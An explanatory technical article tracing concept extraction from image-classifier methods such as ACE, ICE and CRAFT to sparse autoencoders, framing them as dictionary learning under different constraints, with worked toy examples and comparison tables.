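# From classical concept extraction to sparse autoencoders: what stayed the same and what scale changed

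## Concepts as directions inside a neural network

Concept extraction methods help explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking down the numbers it produces partway through its computation into parts that a person can recognise, such as stripes, wheels or legal language. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers, which sort photographs into fixed classes like "zebra" or "police van", and usually applied them to one class at a time. From 2023, researchers applied a related technique, the sparse autoencoder, to language models, and the number of extracted concepts grew from dozens to millions. Researchers disagree about whether this growth produced a new kind of method or a larger version of the old one, but both approaches start from the same view of what happens inside a network.

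### Activations, and cutting a network in two

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the whole list that a layer produces for one input is an activation. A language model has one activation per layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers when this research began, a layer produces one list for each patch of the image. The network applies the same weights to every patch, so the lists for a dog's ear in two different corners are comparable. Many classifiers then average the patch lists into one before the final step.

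A neural network can be written as two parts, split at any layer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) calls the first part h, which turns an input x into an activation a = h(x), and the second part g, which turns the activation into the output. The whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). The split is only notation, but it lets a researcher alter the activation by hand, run g on the altered version, and see whether the output changes.

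The layer at which the network is cut affects how easily concepts can be told apart. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of successive layers. Colours were easy to recognise at every depth, while people and objects became easier towards the end of the network. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore cut just before the final step. Cutting there also means that the remaining part, g, is usually a weighted sum, so a concept has the same weight for every image. But Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, noted a drawback. A classifier has to group all the images of one class together by its last layer, which blends concepts that were still separate in earlier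 layers.

### Why directions

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per concept. The AI company Anthropic (2022) described an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve, and another for a dog's snout. Some real neurons respond to a single concept in this way, but many do not, and Anthropic's researchers found that such neurons are rare in language models. The best-known counterexample is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

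So researchers looked at combinations of neurons instead. An activation of p numbers is a point in a space with p dimensions, and a weighted combination of neurons is a direction in that space. A concept vector is a direction that represents a concept. To check an activation for the concept, one multiplies the activation and the concept vector entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product). A high total suggests the concept is strongly present.

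The idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions became popular through work on language. In a 2013 network that represented each word by a list of numbers, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces what became of this observation, which was less general than it first looked. One well-known set of word representations scored 75% on early analogy tests but under 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis now has a strong version, which covers all concepts, and a weak version, which covers only some.

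Counterexamples refute the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral, and no single direction captures either shape. The weak version, which covers only some concepts, has a great deal of support, but it is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept that failed. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They also distinguish whether an activation contains information about a concept from whether later layers use that information, which researchers often conflate. A simple classifier can show that the information is present, but testing whether later layers use it requires changing the activation and observing the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the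 hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings rather than a universal law, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

Some researchers dispute the case against single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from an image model whose design flaws made the late layers look incoherent. With ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. In language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's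 output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results are largely compatible with the idea of concept vectors, because a neuron is also a direction, one that runs along a single axis of the space. They do cast doubt on whether researchers need a second procedure to find better directions than the network's own neurons.

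### Testing labelled concepts and discovering new ones

Kim and colleagues used labeled examples to find their concept vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, for example, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, and runs both sets through the first part of the network. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector for "striped" is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Finally, the analyst nudges the activations of zebra photographs in this direction and records whether the zebra score goes up.

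The procedure can work with few examples. For one class, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough. It also suits fields where experts already have a vocabulary. Kim and colleagues used it on a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, with concepts that doctors use in diagnosis, such as small aneurysms and laser scars. Because any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random one, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and threw out concepts whose effect was not consistent. A vector may also capture something other than what its label suggests. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a vector for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the examples.

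A deeper limitation is that the method can only test concepts somebody thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), who introduced the discovery method ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, observed that the space of possible concepts may be unlimited and that "humans might fail to choose the right concepts to query". For the class "basketball", the most important concept that ACE found was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They then checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. An analyst working from a list of likely concepts would have started with the ball and might well never have tested jerseys.

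Lee and colleagues describe a clearer example from outside image recognition, in a network trained on the board game Othello. Simple classifiers that tried to read from the network's activations whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers instead had them predict whether the disc was "mine" or "yours". The activations did contain the information, but it was easier to read in terms of whose disc it was than in terms of color.

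*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concept detection from concept discovery. In detection, the user specifies a concept and looks for something in the activations that matches it, whereas in discovery a procedure first constructs representations without any annotations, and people interpret them afterwards, for instance by looking at the images that score highest. A vector for "striped" can be checked against labelled photographs of stripes, but a discovered vector comes with no label to check it against. Discovery still depends on human choices, since somebody has to pick the images, the layer and usually the number of concepts.

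### The table, the dictionary and the code

Most discovery methods share one calculation, which a toy example can illustrate. The example network's activations have only four numbers, and its inputs are three photographs: a dog on grass, a dog in close-up, and an empty lawn. A discovery method has produced two concept vectors, "fur" = (2, 1, 0, 0) and "grass" = (0, 1, 2, 2).

| Photograph | Activation | Amount of fur | Amount of grass | Rebuilt activation |
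|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (6, 5, 5, 3) | 3 | 2 | (6, 5, 4, 4) |
| Dog in close-up | (8, 4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | (8, 4, 0, 0) |
| Empty lawn | (0, 3, 6, 6) | 0 | 3 | (0, 3, 6, 6) |

The activations, stacked one per row, form the activation table. The two concept vectors together form the dictionary. A photograph's code is its pair of amounts, so the code for the dog on grass is three parts fur and two parts grass. Multiplying each concept vector by its amount and adding the results gives the reconstruction. The reconstruction is exact for two of the photographs and slightly off for the dog on grass, where the third number is too low by 1 and the fourth is too high by 1. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the two concepts do not account for.

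The second neuron is active for all three photographs, so its activity alone isn't enough to distinguish a dog from a lawn. The two concept vectors overlap in that neuron, so the dot product of the lawn's activation with "fur" is 3, even though the picture has no fur. Fitting the amounts of both concepts together removes this false reading, which is why a code differs from a set of dot products.

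In the notation of Fel, Boutin and colleagues, the activation table A has n rows, one per image, and p columns, one per neuron. The dictionary V holds k concept vectors of length p, the codes form a table U with n rows and k columns, and the aim is

A ≈ UVᵀ,

with the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. In the toy case n is 3, p is 4 and k is 2. In their own experiments they used 16,000 images for each class. Once a dictionary exists, a new image gets its code in the same way: the dictionary stays fixed, and the procedure looks for the amounts that best rebuild the new activation.

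A small reconstruction error is not enough to identify the right dictionary. If we replaced "fur" with a mixed vector, "fur plus grass", we could still rebuild every photograph equally well. The dog in close-up would become four parts of the mixture minus four parts of grass. A rule against negative amounts excludes this description. Every method needs some such constraint on its dictionary and codes, and the choice of constraint is a major difference between methods.

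Depending on the paper, a concept vector may be called a concept activation vector, a dictionary atom or a decoder column, and a dictionary may be called a concept bank. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that extracting concepts is only the first of two steps. The second is to give each concept an importance score, which measures how much it affects the output. A code doesn't contain this information, because it records only how much of each concept is present. For example, a photograph may contain a lot of grass that makes no difference to the network's score for "dog".

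### What should count as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues proposed three requirements for a concept rather than an exact definition. The first is meaningfulness. An example of the concept should make sense on its own, like a patch of texture or a part of an object but unlike a single pixel, and different people should give it similar meanings. The second is coherency, which requires examples of a concept to look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. The third is importance. A concept is important for a class if its presence is necessary for correctly predicting images in that class.

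A concept can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Asphalt appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, so patches of it form a consistent group that anyone can recognise, but it didn't matter to the prediction. ACE also found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high importance. These look like duplicates to a person, but Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network treats the three surfaces differently. If it does, human judgment is the wrong test of coherency. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues raise the general worry that concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses.

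All three requirements apply to concepts one at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues offered them as a starting point, and they leave out much that one would want to know about a whole dictionary, such as whether it accounts for most of the activation or whether a second run would produce it again. A fuller list of what any method has to answer, whether it extracts twenty concepts or twenty million, looks like this:

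- From which data do the concepts come: the images of one class, or everything the model was built to handle?
- How many concepts should there be, and who or what decides?
- Does the method find the same concepts each time, on a new sample or after a fresh start?
- Are the concepts true to the model, or only a convenient description of its activations?
- Which of them are important to the output?
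- What name should each one have, and how would anyone notice a wrong name?
- Of what use is the result, to a person who wants to understand the model or to someone who wants to change it?

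## How ACE, ICE and CRAFT find concepts in image classifiers

ACE (2019), ICE (2020) and CRAFT (2022) did the most to establish automatic concept extraction for image classifiers. All three build a separate dictionary for each class, so an analyst has to run the whole procedure 1,000 times to cover ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. ICE aims to fix faults in ACE, and CRAFT points out faults in both.

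### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

The method of Kim and colleagues needs example pictures of every concept that it tests. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, to produce those examples without a person having to collect them. They tried it on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using a convolutional network called Inception-V3. For each class the procedure has six steps:

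1. Take 50 training photographs from the class.
2. Cut each photograph into segments, which are patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels. Do this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects down to parts and textures.
3. Resize each segment to fit the network's input, and fill the rest of the frame with a uniform grey.
4. Run each segment through the network and record its activation at a late layer.
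5. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means.
6. Throw out the outliers.

K-means starts with 25 cluster centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. Clustering by distance makes sense because earlier research had found that images with nearby activations in the late layers tend to look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested two other clustering methods, but k-means gave the best results. One of the others typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed a second step to merge them.

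In its last step, ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster. Fifty photographs yield about 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards at least 86% of the segments. It also drops entire clusters that are too rare in the class. For instance, a single photograph of a police van on a lawn can supply many near-identical patches of grass, which form a tight cluster even though grass isn't typical of police vans. The remaining segments then replace the hand-collected examples in the method of Kim and colleagues.

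People found the surviving clusters coherent, but later researchers objected to how ACE forms them. K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, as Fel and colleagues pointed out in *CRAFT*, so a segment that shows a wheel against asphalt has to count as one or the other. Fel and colleagues also worried that the grey filling may bias the clusters, because the network responds to the whole frame, including the grey area and the artificial edge around the segment. Zhang and colleagues raised the problem of lost information. ACE loses some when it discards segments and some when it ignores the distance between each remaining segment and its cluster centre, and it has no way to measure how much.

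### ICE: factorizing the feature map

In ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), Zhang and colleagues pass whole photographs through the network instead of segments. The pieces come from the network's own grid of patches, called a feature map. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the last feature map has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, so a photograph of the usual size adds 49 rows to the activation table. ICE needs no grey filling and keeps every row in the table.

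ICE then breaks down the table by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). In the notation introduced earlier, where A is the activation table, U holds the codes and V is the dictionary, the factorization is

A = UVᵀ + R, with no negative number in U or V.

R is the remainder, which the procedure makes as small as it can. The rule against negative numbers suits these networks because most of them replace negative activations with zero. The rule also affects what the concepts look like. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describes factorizing 2,429 small photographs of faces into 49 components. Because the components could only add up and never cancel out, they became parts of faces such as eyes, noses and lips. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, before ICE, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) had already used NMF on feature maps as part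 of a tool for displaying what a network computes.

K-means is a special case of the same calculation. Its dictionary consists of the cluster centres, and each code is one-hot, with a 1 for the chosen cluster and a 0 for every other. In the toy example of fur and grass, k-means with two clusters groups the two dog photographs together and represents both by their average, which loses the differences between them.

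| Photograph | Activation | Rebuilt by k-means | Rebuilt from fur and grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (6, 5, 5, 3) | (7, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (6, 5, 4, 4) |
| Dog in close-up | (8, 4, 0, 0) | (7, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (8, 4, 0, 0) |
| Empty lawn | (0, 3, 6, 6) | (0, 3, 6, 6) | (0, 3, 6, 6) |

The sum of squared errors is 19.5 for k-means and 2 for NMF. K-means loses the distinction between a dog with grass around it and a dog without. Its one-hot codes also can't represent how strongly a concept is present. A fainter close-up with the activation (2, 1, 0, 0) points in the same direction as (8, 4, 0, 0), so NMF can describe both with different amounts of fur, whereas k-means would need another cluster to reconstruct both exactly.

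On real networks the gap is smaller. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the methods on the last layer of ResNet50 for ten ImageNet classes. The reconstruction error, relative to the size of the activations, was 0.66 for k-means and 0.57 for NMF. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts but requires the concept vectors to be at right angles, did slightly better at 0.54. All three methods leave a large part of the activations unexplained. An advantage of k-means is that each rebuilt activation is the average of a group of real ones, so it stays close to what the network produces, whereas PCA can return negative values, which the network can never produce at that layer.

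ICE is called "invertible" because its codes can be turned back into activations, which the second part of the network uses to make a prediction. The inversion is approximate because the remainder R is lost, and the difference from the original prediction shows how much the explanation has lost. Zhang and colleagues measured this difference by the share of images that keep the same predicted label and by the change in the correct class's score relative to its original size. With 30 or more concepts per class, using the rebuilt activations lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 5%. ACE doesn't allow this test because there is no straightforward way to turn a collection of segments back into an activation.

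### How the factorization is computed

PCA has an efficient exact solution, but NMF doesn't. Gillis explains that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can find the best answer for every table in a reasonable time. Almost all practical algorithms alternate between the two unknown tables instead:

1. Start with a guess for the dictionary.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed and find the non-negative amounts that best rebuild each row.
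3. Keep the amounts fixed and find the non-negative dictionary that best rebuilds the table.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the error hardly falls any more.

Steps 2 and 3 are each easy because, with one table fixed, the error is convex (bowl-shaped), so moving downhill from any point leads to the bottom. Step 2 also splits into many small problems, because the amounts for one row don't affect the error of another. If the algorithm solves each step exactly, the error never goes up.

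When both tables can change, the error is no longer shaped like a bowl. In a bowl, the point halfway between two lowest points is just as low. The simplest case where this fails is writing 1 as a product of two positive numbers. Both 2 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 are exact, but the point halfway between them is 1.25 × 1.25, which is about 1.56 instead of 1.

As a result, the alternation can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Suppose that two photographs have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that the dictionary has room for one concept vector. If the initial guess is (0, 1), the best amounts are 0 for the first photograph and 1 for the second. Given those amounts, the best concept vector is again (0, 1), so the squared error stays at 4. If the initial guess is (1, 0), the procedure stays there with an error of 1. A small change to the concept vector would be enough for the procedure to leave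 the first solution, but larger problems can have local minima, where every small change increases the error.

Fel and colleagues state in *CRAFT* that the alternation eventually reaches a local minimum. Gillis says, more cautiously, that standard algorithms can at best guarantee a stationary point, which could also be a point like the one in the example. Either way, the result depends on the starting tables. According to *Adaptive computation of the Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (NMF)* (2019), users therefore typically run such algorithms several times from different ones.

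Even when negative numbers are ruled out, more than one dictionary may rebuild the activations perfectly. Gillis gives an example that amounts to four activations, (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A dictionary of the three single neurons rebuilds them without error. So does a dictionary of the first three activations, since the fourth is half the sum of the other three. A reader would conclude from the first dictionary that the network represents three separate properties, and from the second that it represents three pairs of properties.

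### CRAFT: crops of what the model recognises

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) also uses NMF, but it fills the activation table from different photographs. ACE and ICE use photographs that people have labelled as, say, police vans, while CRAFT uses those that the model classifies as police vans, whatever their labels. If the model mistakes some ambulances for police vans, those pictures are included, and a concept that contributes to the confusion can show up in the dictionary. Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, argue that using only correctly classified pictures could hide such failures, and that the purpose is to understand the model, not the people who labelled the data.

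CRAFT takes random rectangular crops from each photograph and enlarges them to the network's input size. This avoids ACE's grey filling. The crops also resemble training inputs, because developers commonly train modern classifiers on crops. A rectangle usually contains some background along with the object, which would be a problem for k-means because it assigns each crop to a single cluster. NMF can describe a crop as part wheel and part asphalt, so a crop doesn't have to contain only one concept.

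For each crop, CRAFT averages the feature map over all positions, which leaves a single row of numbers. This row summarises the whole crop and may capture a concept that is spread across it, whereas each row in ICE describes a single position in the grid. Fel and colleagues present averaging as a remedy for a different weakness. They say that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as distinct concepts because it works on separate positions. ICE's procedure doesn't seem to have this weakness, because all positions share one dictionary, so two patches of grass with similar activations would get similar codes wherever they are.

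Factorizing the averaged activations gives the dictionary. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class in their experiments. The software from deel-ai, the project behind CRAFT, defaults to 20 concepts and 64-pixel-wide crops.

To find the code of a new image x, which can be a whole photograph, CRAFT solves a non-negative least-squares problem:

minimise ½‖h(x) − uVᵀ‖² over all codes u with no negative entry.

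Here h(x) is again the activation averaged over positions. This is the same calculation as step 2 of the alternation, applied to one row. In the toy example, suppose a new close-up of a dog has the activation (4, 1, 0, 0). Without the rule against negative numbers, the best fit would be about 1.82 parts fur and −0.09 parts grass, but a negative amount of grass has no obvious meaning. The rule changes the fit to 1.8 parts fur and no grass, which makes the error slightly larger.

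### From a concept back to the pixels

A code records which concepts are in a photograph but not where they are. In ICE the location is easy to recover because every position in the feature map has its own code. Zhang and colleagues display the amount of one concept at each position as a heat map over the photograph. They rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and highlight the positions above 0.5.

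CRAFT has averaged the positions away, so Fel and colleagues measure how much each pixel influences the amount of a concept. They call the result a concept attribution map. A common way to measure a pixel's influence is to compute a gradient, the rate at which a result changes when the pixel changes slightly. But the gradient is hard to compute here because the amounts in the code come from a search for the best fit, not from a formula that can be differentiated directly.

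Their solution is implicit differentiation. At the best fit, certain equations relate the activation to the code. If the activation changes slightly, the code must change so that the equations still hold, which determines the gradient without retracing the steps of the search. For the new close-up, the amount of grass is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the amount of fur is the dot product of the activation with (2, 1, 0, 0), divided by 5. Raising the first neuron from 4 to 4.1 raises the amount of fur from 1.8 to 1.84. The network's ordinary gradient then connects the neurons to the pixels. The equations involve auxiliary quantities that the usual NMF software doesn't return, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

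A simpler but slower alternative, which needs no gradients, is to cover parts of the photograph, compute a new code each time, and see when the amount of the concept drops.

Fel and colleagues demonstrate the maps on a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary heat map shows only which regions influenced the decision. CRAFT linked the decision to two concepts and their locations: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when shoveling snow. The network apparently responded to the legs of the spacesuit as it would to ski pants. The researchers chose these names by interpreting the image crops in which each concept was strongest.

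### Why all three work near the last layer

Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a late one, "mixed_8", as the best compromise between layers that compare textures well and layers that compare objects well. Zhang and colleagues used the last feature map, mainly because each concept then has a fixed weight in the class score, and later researchers have often done the same. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) criticise all three methods for fitting their dictionaries to the activations without regard to the predictions, but they too work at the layer just before the output. They chose this layer to make their results comparable with earlier work and to get concepts at the level of recognisable parts, since earlier layers mostly yield edges and textures.

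*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool built around ACE. It uses the same 50 photographs and three segment sizes as ACE, but takes the activations from a middle layer of a different network, GoogLeNet, and defaults to 10 clusters. Users can change the layer.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues said that ACE, ICE and CRAFT generally relied on deep layers without quantitative or theoretical justification. This is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, whose point about fixed weights is a theoretical reason, but nobody had compared the layers systematically. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared four successive depths of a ResNet50, again with ten ImageNet classes. At each depth they ran k-means, PCA and NMF and measured the reconstruction error, the sparsity of the codes, the stability of the concepts across different samples, and two aspects of the similarity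 between reconstructed and real activations. The overall trend favoured the last layer, and estimates of each concept's importance also became more faithful towards the end of the network.

The comparison supports the usual practice, but it covers only one network and doesn't show whether late layers blend concepts together. Activations that lie close together should be easier to rebuild from a small dictionary, whether or not its vectors represent separate concepts. None of the five measures tests whether a person would recognise a vector as one concept.

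CRAFT has a partial remedy, the "recursive" step in its name. When a concept from a late layer is hard to understand, the analyst takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorization on their activations from an earlier layer, where the concept's parts may still be separate.

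## The case that sparse autoencoders are the same method under a different constraint

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network whose encoder turns an activation into a code and whose decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of concept vectors weighted by the code. Training makes the reconstruction error small while keeping most of the numbers in the code at zero. K-means and NMF also rebuild activations as weighted sums of concept vectors, which is why some researchers see the SAE as a continuation of the older work on image classifiers.

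Fel, Boutin and colleagues gave this view its most exact form. They wrote k-means, PCA, NMF and the sparse autoencoder as a single problem:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² over all permitted codes U and dictionaries V.

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared errors over the whole activation table. Problems of this kind go by the name of dictionary learning, and in this scheme the methods differ only in what they permit:

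| Method | Permitted codes (U) | Permitted dictionaries (V) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | any |
| PCA | any | concept vectors of length 1, at right angles (VᵀV = I) |
| NMF | no negative numbers | no negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | the output of a neural network, U = ψ(A), with at most K non-zero numbers per row | any |

The paper by Fel, Boutin and colleagues first appeared in June 2023, a few months before the best-known papers on sparse autoencoders for language models. A later version cites one of those papers, so the dates alone don't settle who saw the connection first. Sparse autoencoders were not new, and for that row of the scheme the paper cites a design about ten years older.

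### What each constraint does

Suppose k-means has found the centres (3, 0) and (0, 2). For the activation (3, 2), the code selects the nearer centre, (3, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4.

PCA's concept vectors point in the directions in which the activations vary most. No other dictionary with the same number of concepts can achieve a lower total error. But Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that PCA may miss a dog's head if it is equally present in every photograph of the class "dog", because it then adds nothing to the variation.

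NMF with the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the code (3, 2) and no error. If its algorithm finds the best solution, NMF never has a larger error than k-means with the same number of concepts. This is because k-means codes are non-negative, and so are the centres when the activations are non-negative, which makes every k-means solution a permitted NMF solution.

Adding a third concept vector, the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 along the diagonal, makes the dictionary overcomplete, with three vectors for two dimensions. The exact code is then no longer unique. Three parts of the first vector and two of the second still give zero error, but so do one part of the first and about 2.83 parts of the diagonal. Choosing between these codes requires another criterion.

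Many sparse autoencoders use an L1 penalty to select a code, adding the sum of the amounts to the training loss. The first code sums to 5 and the second to 3.83, so the second has the lower penalty. The concept vectors must have a fixed or limited length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every vector and halving every amount.

The scheme itself caps the number of non-zero amounts instead of using a penalty, and the two rules aren't interchangeable. Both codes fit under a cap of K = 2, so the cap doesn't distinguish between them. If K = 1, neither fits, and the best remaining code is 3.54 parts of the diagonal, which rebuilds the activation as (2.5, 2.5) with a squared error of 0.5.

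Reconstruction error alone is little evidence of an overcomplete dictionary's quality. A dictionary with at least as many concept vectors as neurons could include the neurons themselves and reconstruct their activations perfectly. The older methods avoided this problem by using few concepts, since 25 vectors can't exactly reproduce the activations of 2,048 neurons.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that the older dictionaries, like those of sparse autoencoders, are usually overcomplete once the classes are combined. With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet50 has 25,000 concept vectors for the 2,048 neurons of its last layer. Any one image uses at most the 25 that belong to its class. A full analysis of a classifier therefore amounts to a sparse code over a large dictionary, although most of the sparsity comes from the division into classes rather than from a penalty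 or a cap.

### How the three older methods compare

The ResNet50 errors given earlier come from a larger test, in which Fel, Boutin and colleagues also ran PCA, k-means and NMF on the last layers of two other image classifiers, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

| Measure | Network | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Relative error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
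| Relative error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | ResNet50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

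To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the resulting vectors as closely as possible, and measured how much the vectors in each pair differed. They describe the sparsity figures as shares of non-zero numbers, but the figures only make sense as shares of zeros, because a k-means code has just one non-zero entry.

The ranking is the same on all three networks. PCA has the lowest error but uses every concept for every image, and its concepts change most from sample to sample. K-means has the highest error but uses only one concept per image, and its concepts change least. NMF comes between them on all three measures, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues chose it as the best compromise. NMF's codes are still far from sparse by later standards. The k-means sparsity of 0.95 implies 20 concepts per class, so NMF used about 6 to 11 of the 20 for a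 typical image.

The test did not include the sparse autoencoder, so Fel, Boutin and colleagues' case for grouping the sparse autoencoder with the other methods is mostly algebraic. They showed only one example, in an illustration for the class "rabbit" that placed it next to the other methods. It had a three-layer encoder and ten concepts, which made it as small as the older dictionaries. They relied on a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, to make the codes about as sparse as those of NMF, instead of capping the number of non-zero amounts.

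### Concept cones and hidden causes

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) extended the scheme to archetypal analysis and concept bottleneck models. Archetypal analysis requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, a requirement that k-means centres already meet. Concept bottleneck models first predict human-labelled concepts, such as hair colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The predicted concept scores run from 0 to 1, so a labelled concept, like one from NMF, can be present or absent but not negative.

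Rocchi and colleagues describe the structure these methods share as a concept cone, which is the set of activations a dictionary can build from non-negative amounts of its concept vectors. For the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, the cone is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. It contains the activation (3, 2) but not (2, 3), for which the dictionary's closest approximation is (2.5, 2.5). On this account, supervised and unsupervised methods are both ways of selecting a cone, and a dictionary can reproduce a concept from another dictionary if and only if its own cone contains that concept.

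One test of whether a sparse autoencoder has found sensible concepts is therefore whether its cone contains the concept vectors that another model learned from human labels. But a cone shows only what a dictionary can build, and different dictionaries can have the same cone. Adding (1, 1) to a dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves the cone unchanged but changes the preferred code for (3, 2). A large dictionary's cone can also fill the whole space, in which case it contains every labelled concept and passes the test automatically. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) are enough to fill the plane.

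Rocchi and colleagues therefore also ask whether a few concept vectors are enough to rebuild a labelled one. They combine several measures, after showing that none is enough alone. They include PCA's constraint in their list and state that all the codes are non-negative, but PCA's codes can be negative.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as hidden causes of activations. It assumes that some process draws the amount of each concept at random, then turns these amounts into an activation. Extracting concepts means working backwards from the activations, and each method corresponds to a set of assumptions about the process. Sparse dictionary learning assumes that few amounts are non-zero and that the activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors. Independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, assumes instead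 that the amounts vary independently of one another.

With this approach, we can ask when the activations determine the dictionary. Suppose that no code has more than s non-zero amounts and that every combination of s concepts can occur. Squires and Ravikumar rederive the classic result that the dictionary is then unique, apart from the order and scale of its vectors, if every set of 2s vectors in it is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The example with the diagonal can't meet this condition. Its codes have two non-zero amounts, so every set of four vectors would have to be independent, but even three vectors in a plane never are.

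Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition. A researcher could check it after training, but an exact check is NP-hard, so only approximate checks are feasible for large dictionaries. Sparse autoencoders therefore share a weakness with NMF, which uses the same equation: quite different dictionaries may explain the same activations.

### Older factorizations on newer models

The usual comparison between the two families doesn't isolate the difference in method, because the older work used small dictionaries on image classifiers and the newer work uses huge ones on language models. If the methods differ only in their constraints, the older factorizations should also work on the newer models.

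In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) applied CRAFT's procedure to text classifiers, mainly ones built on the language model RoBERTa. They took whole texts or sentences that the classifier gave the same label and factorized their activations into 10 or 20 concepts. They added a ReLU to the last part of the classifier because NMF can't handle negative numbers, which language models' activations usually include.

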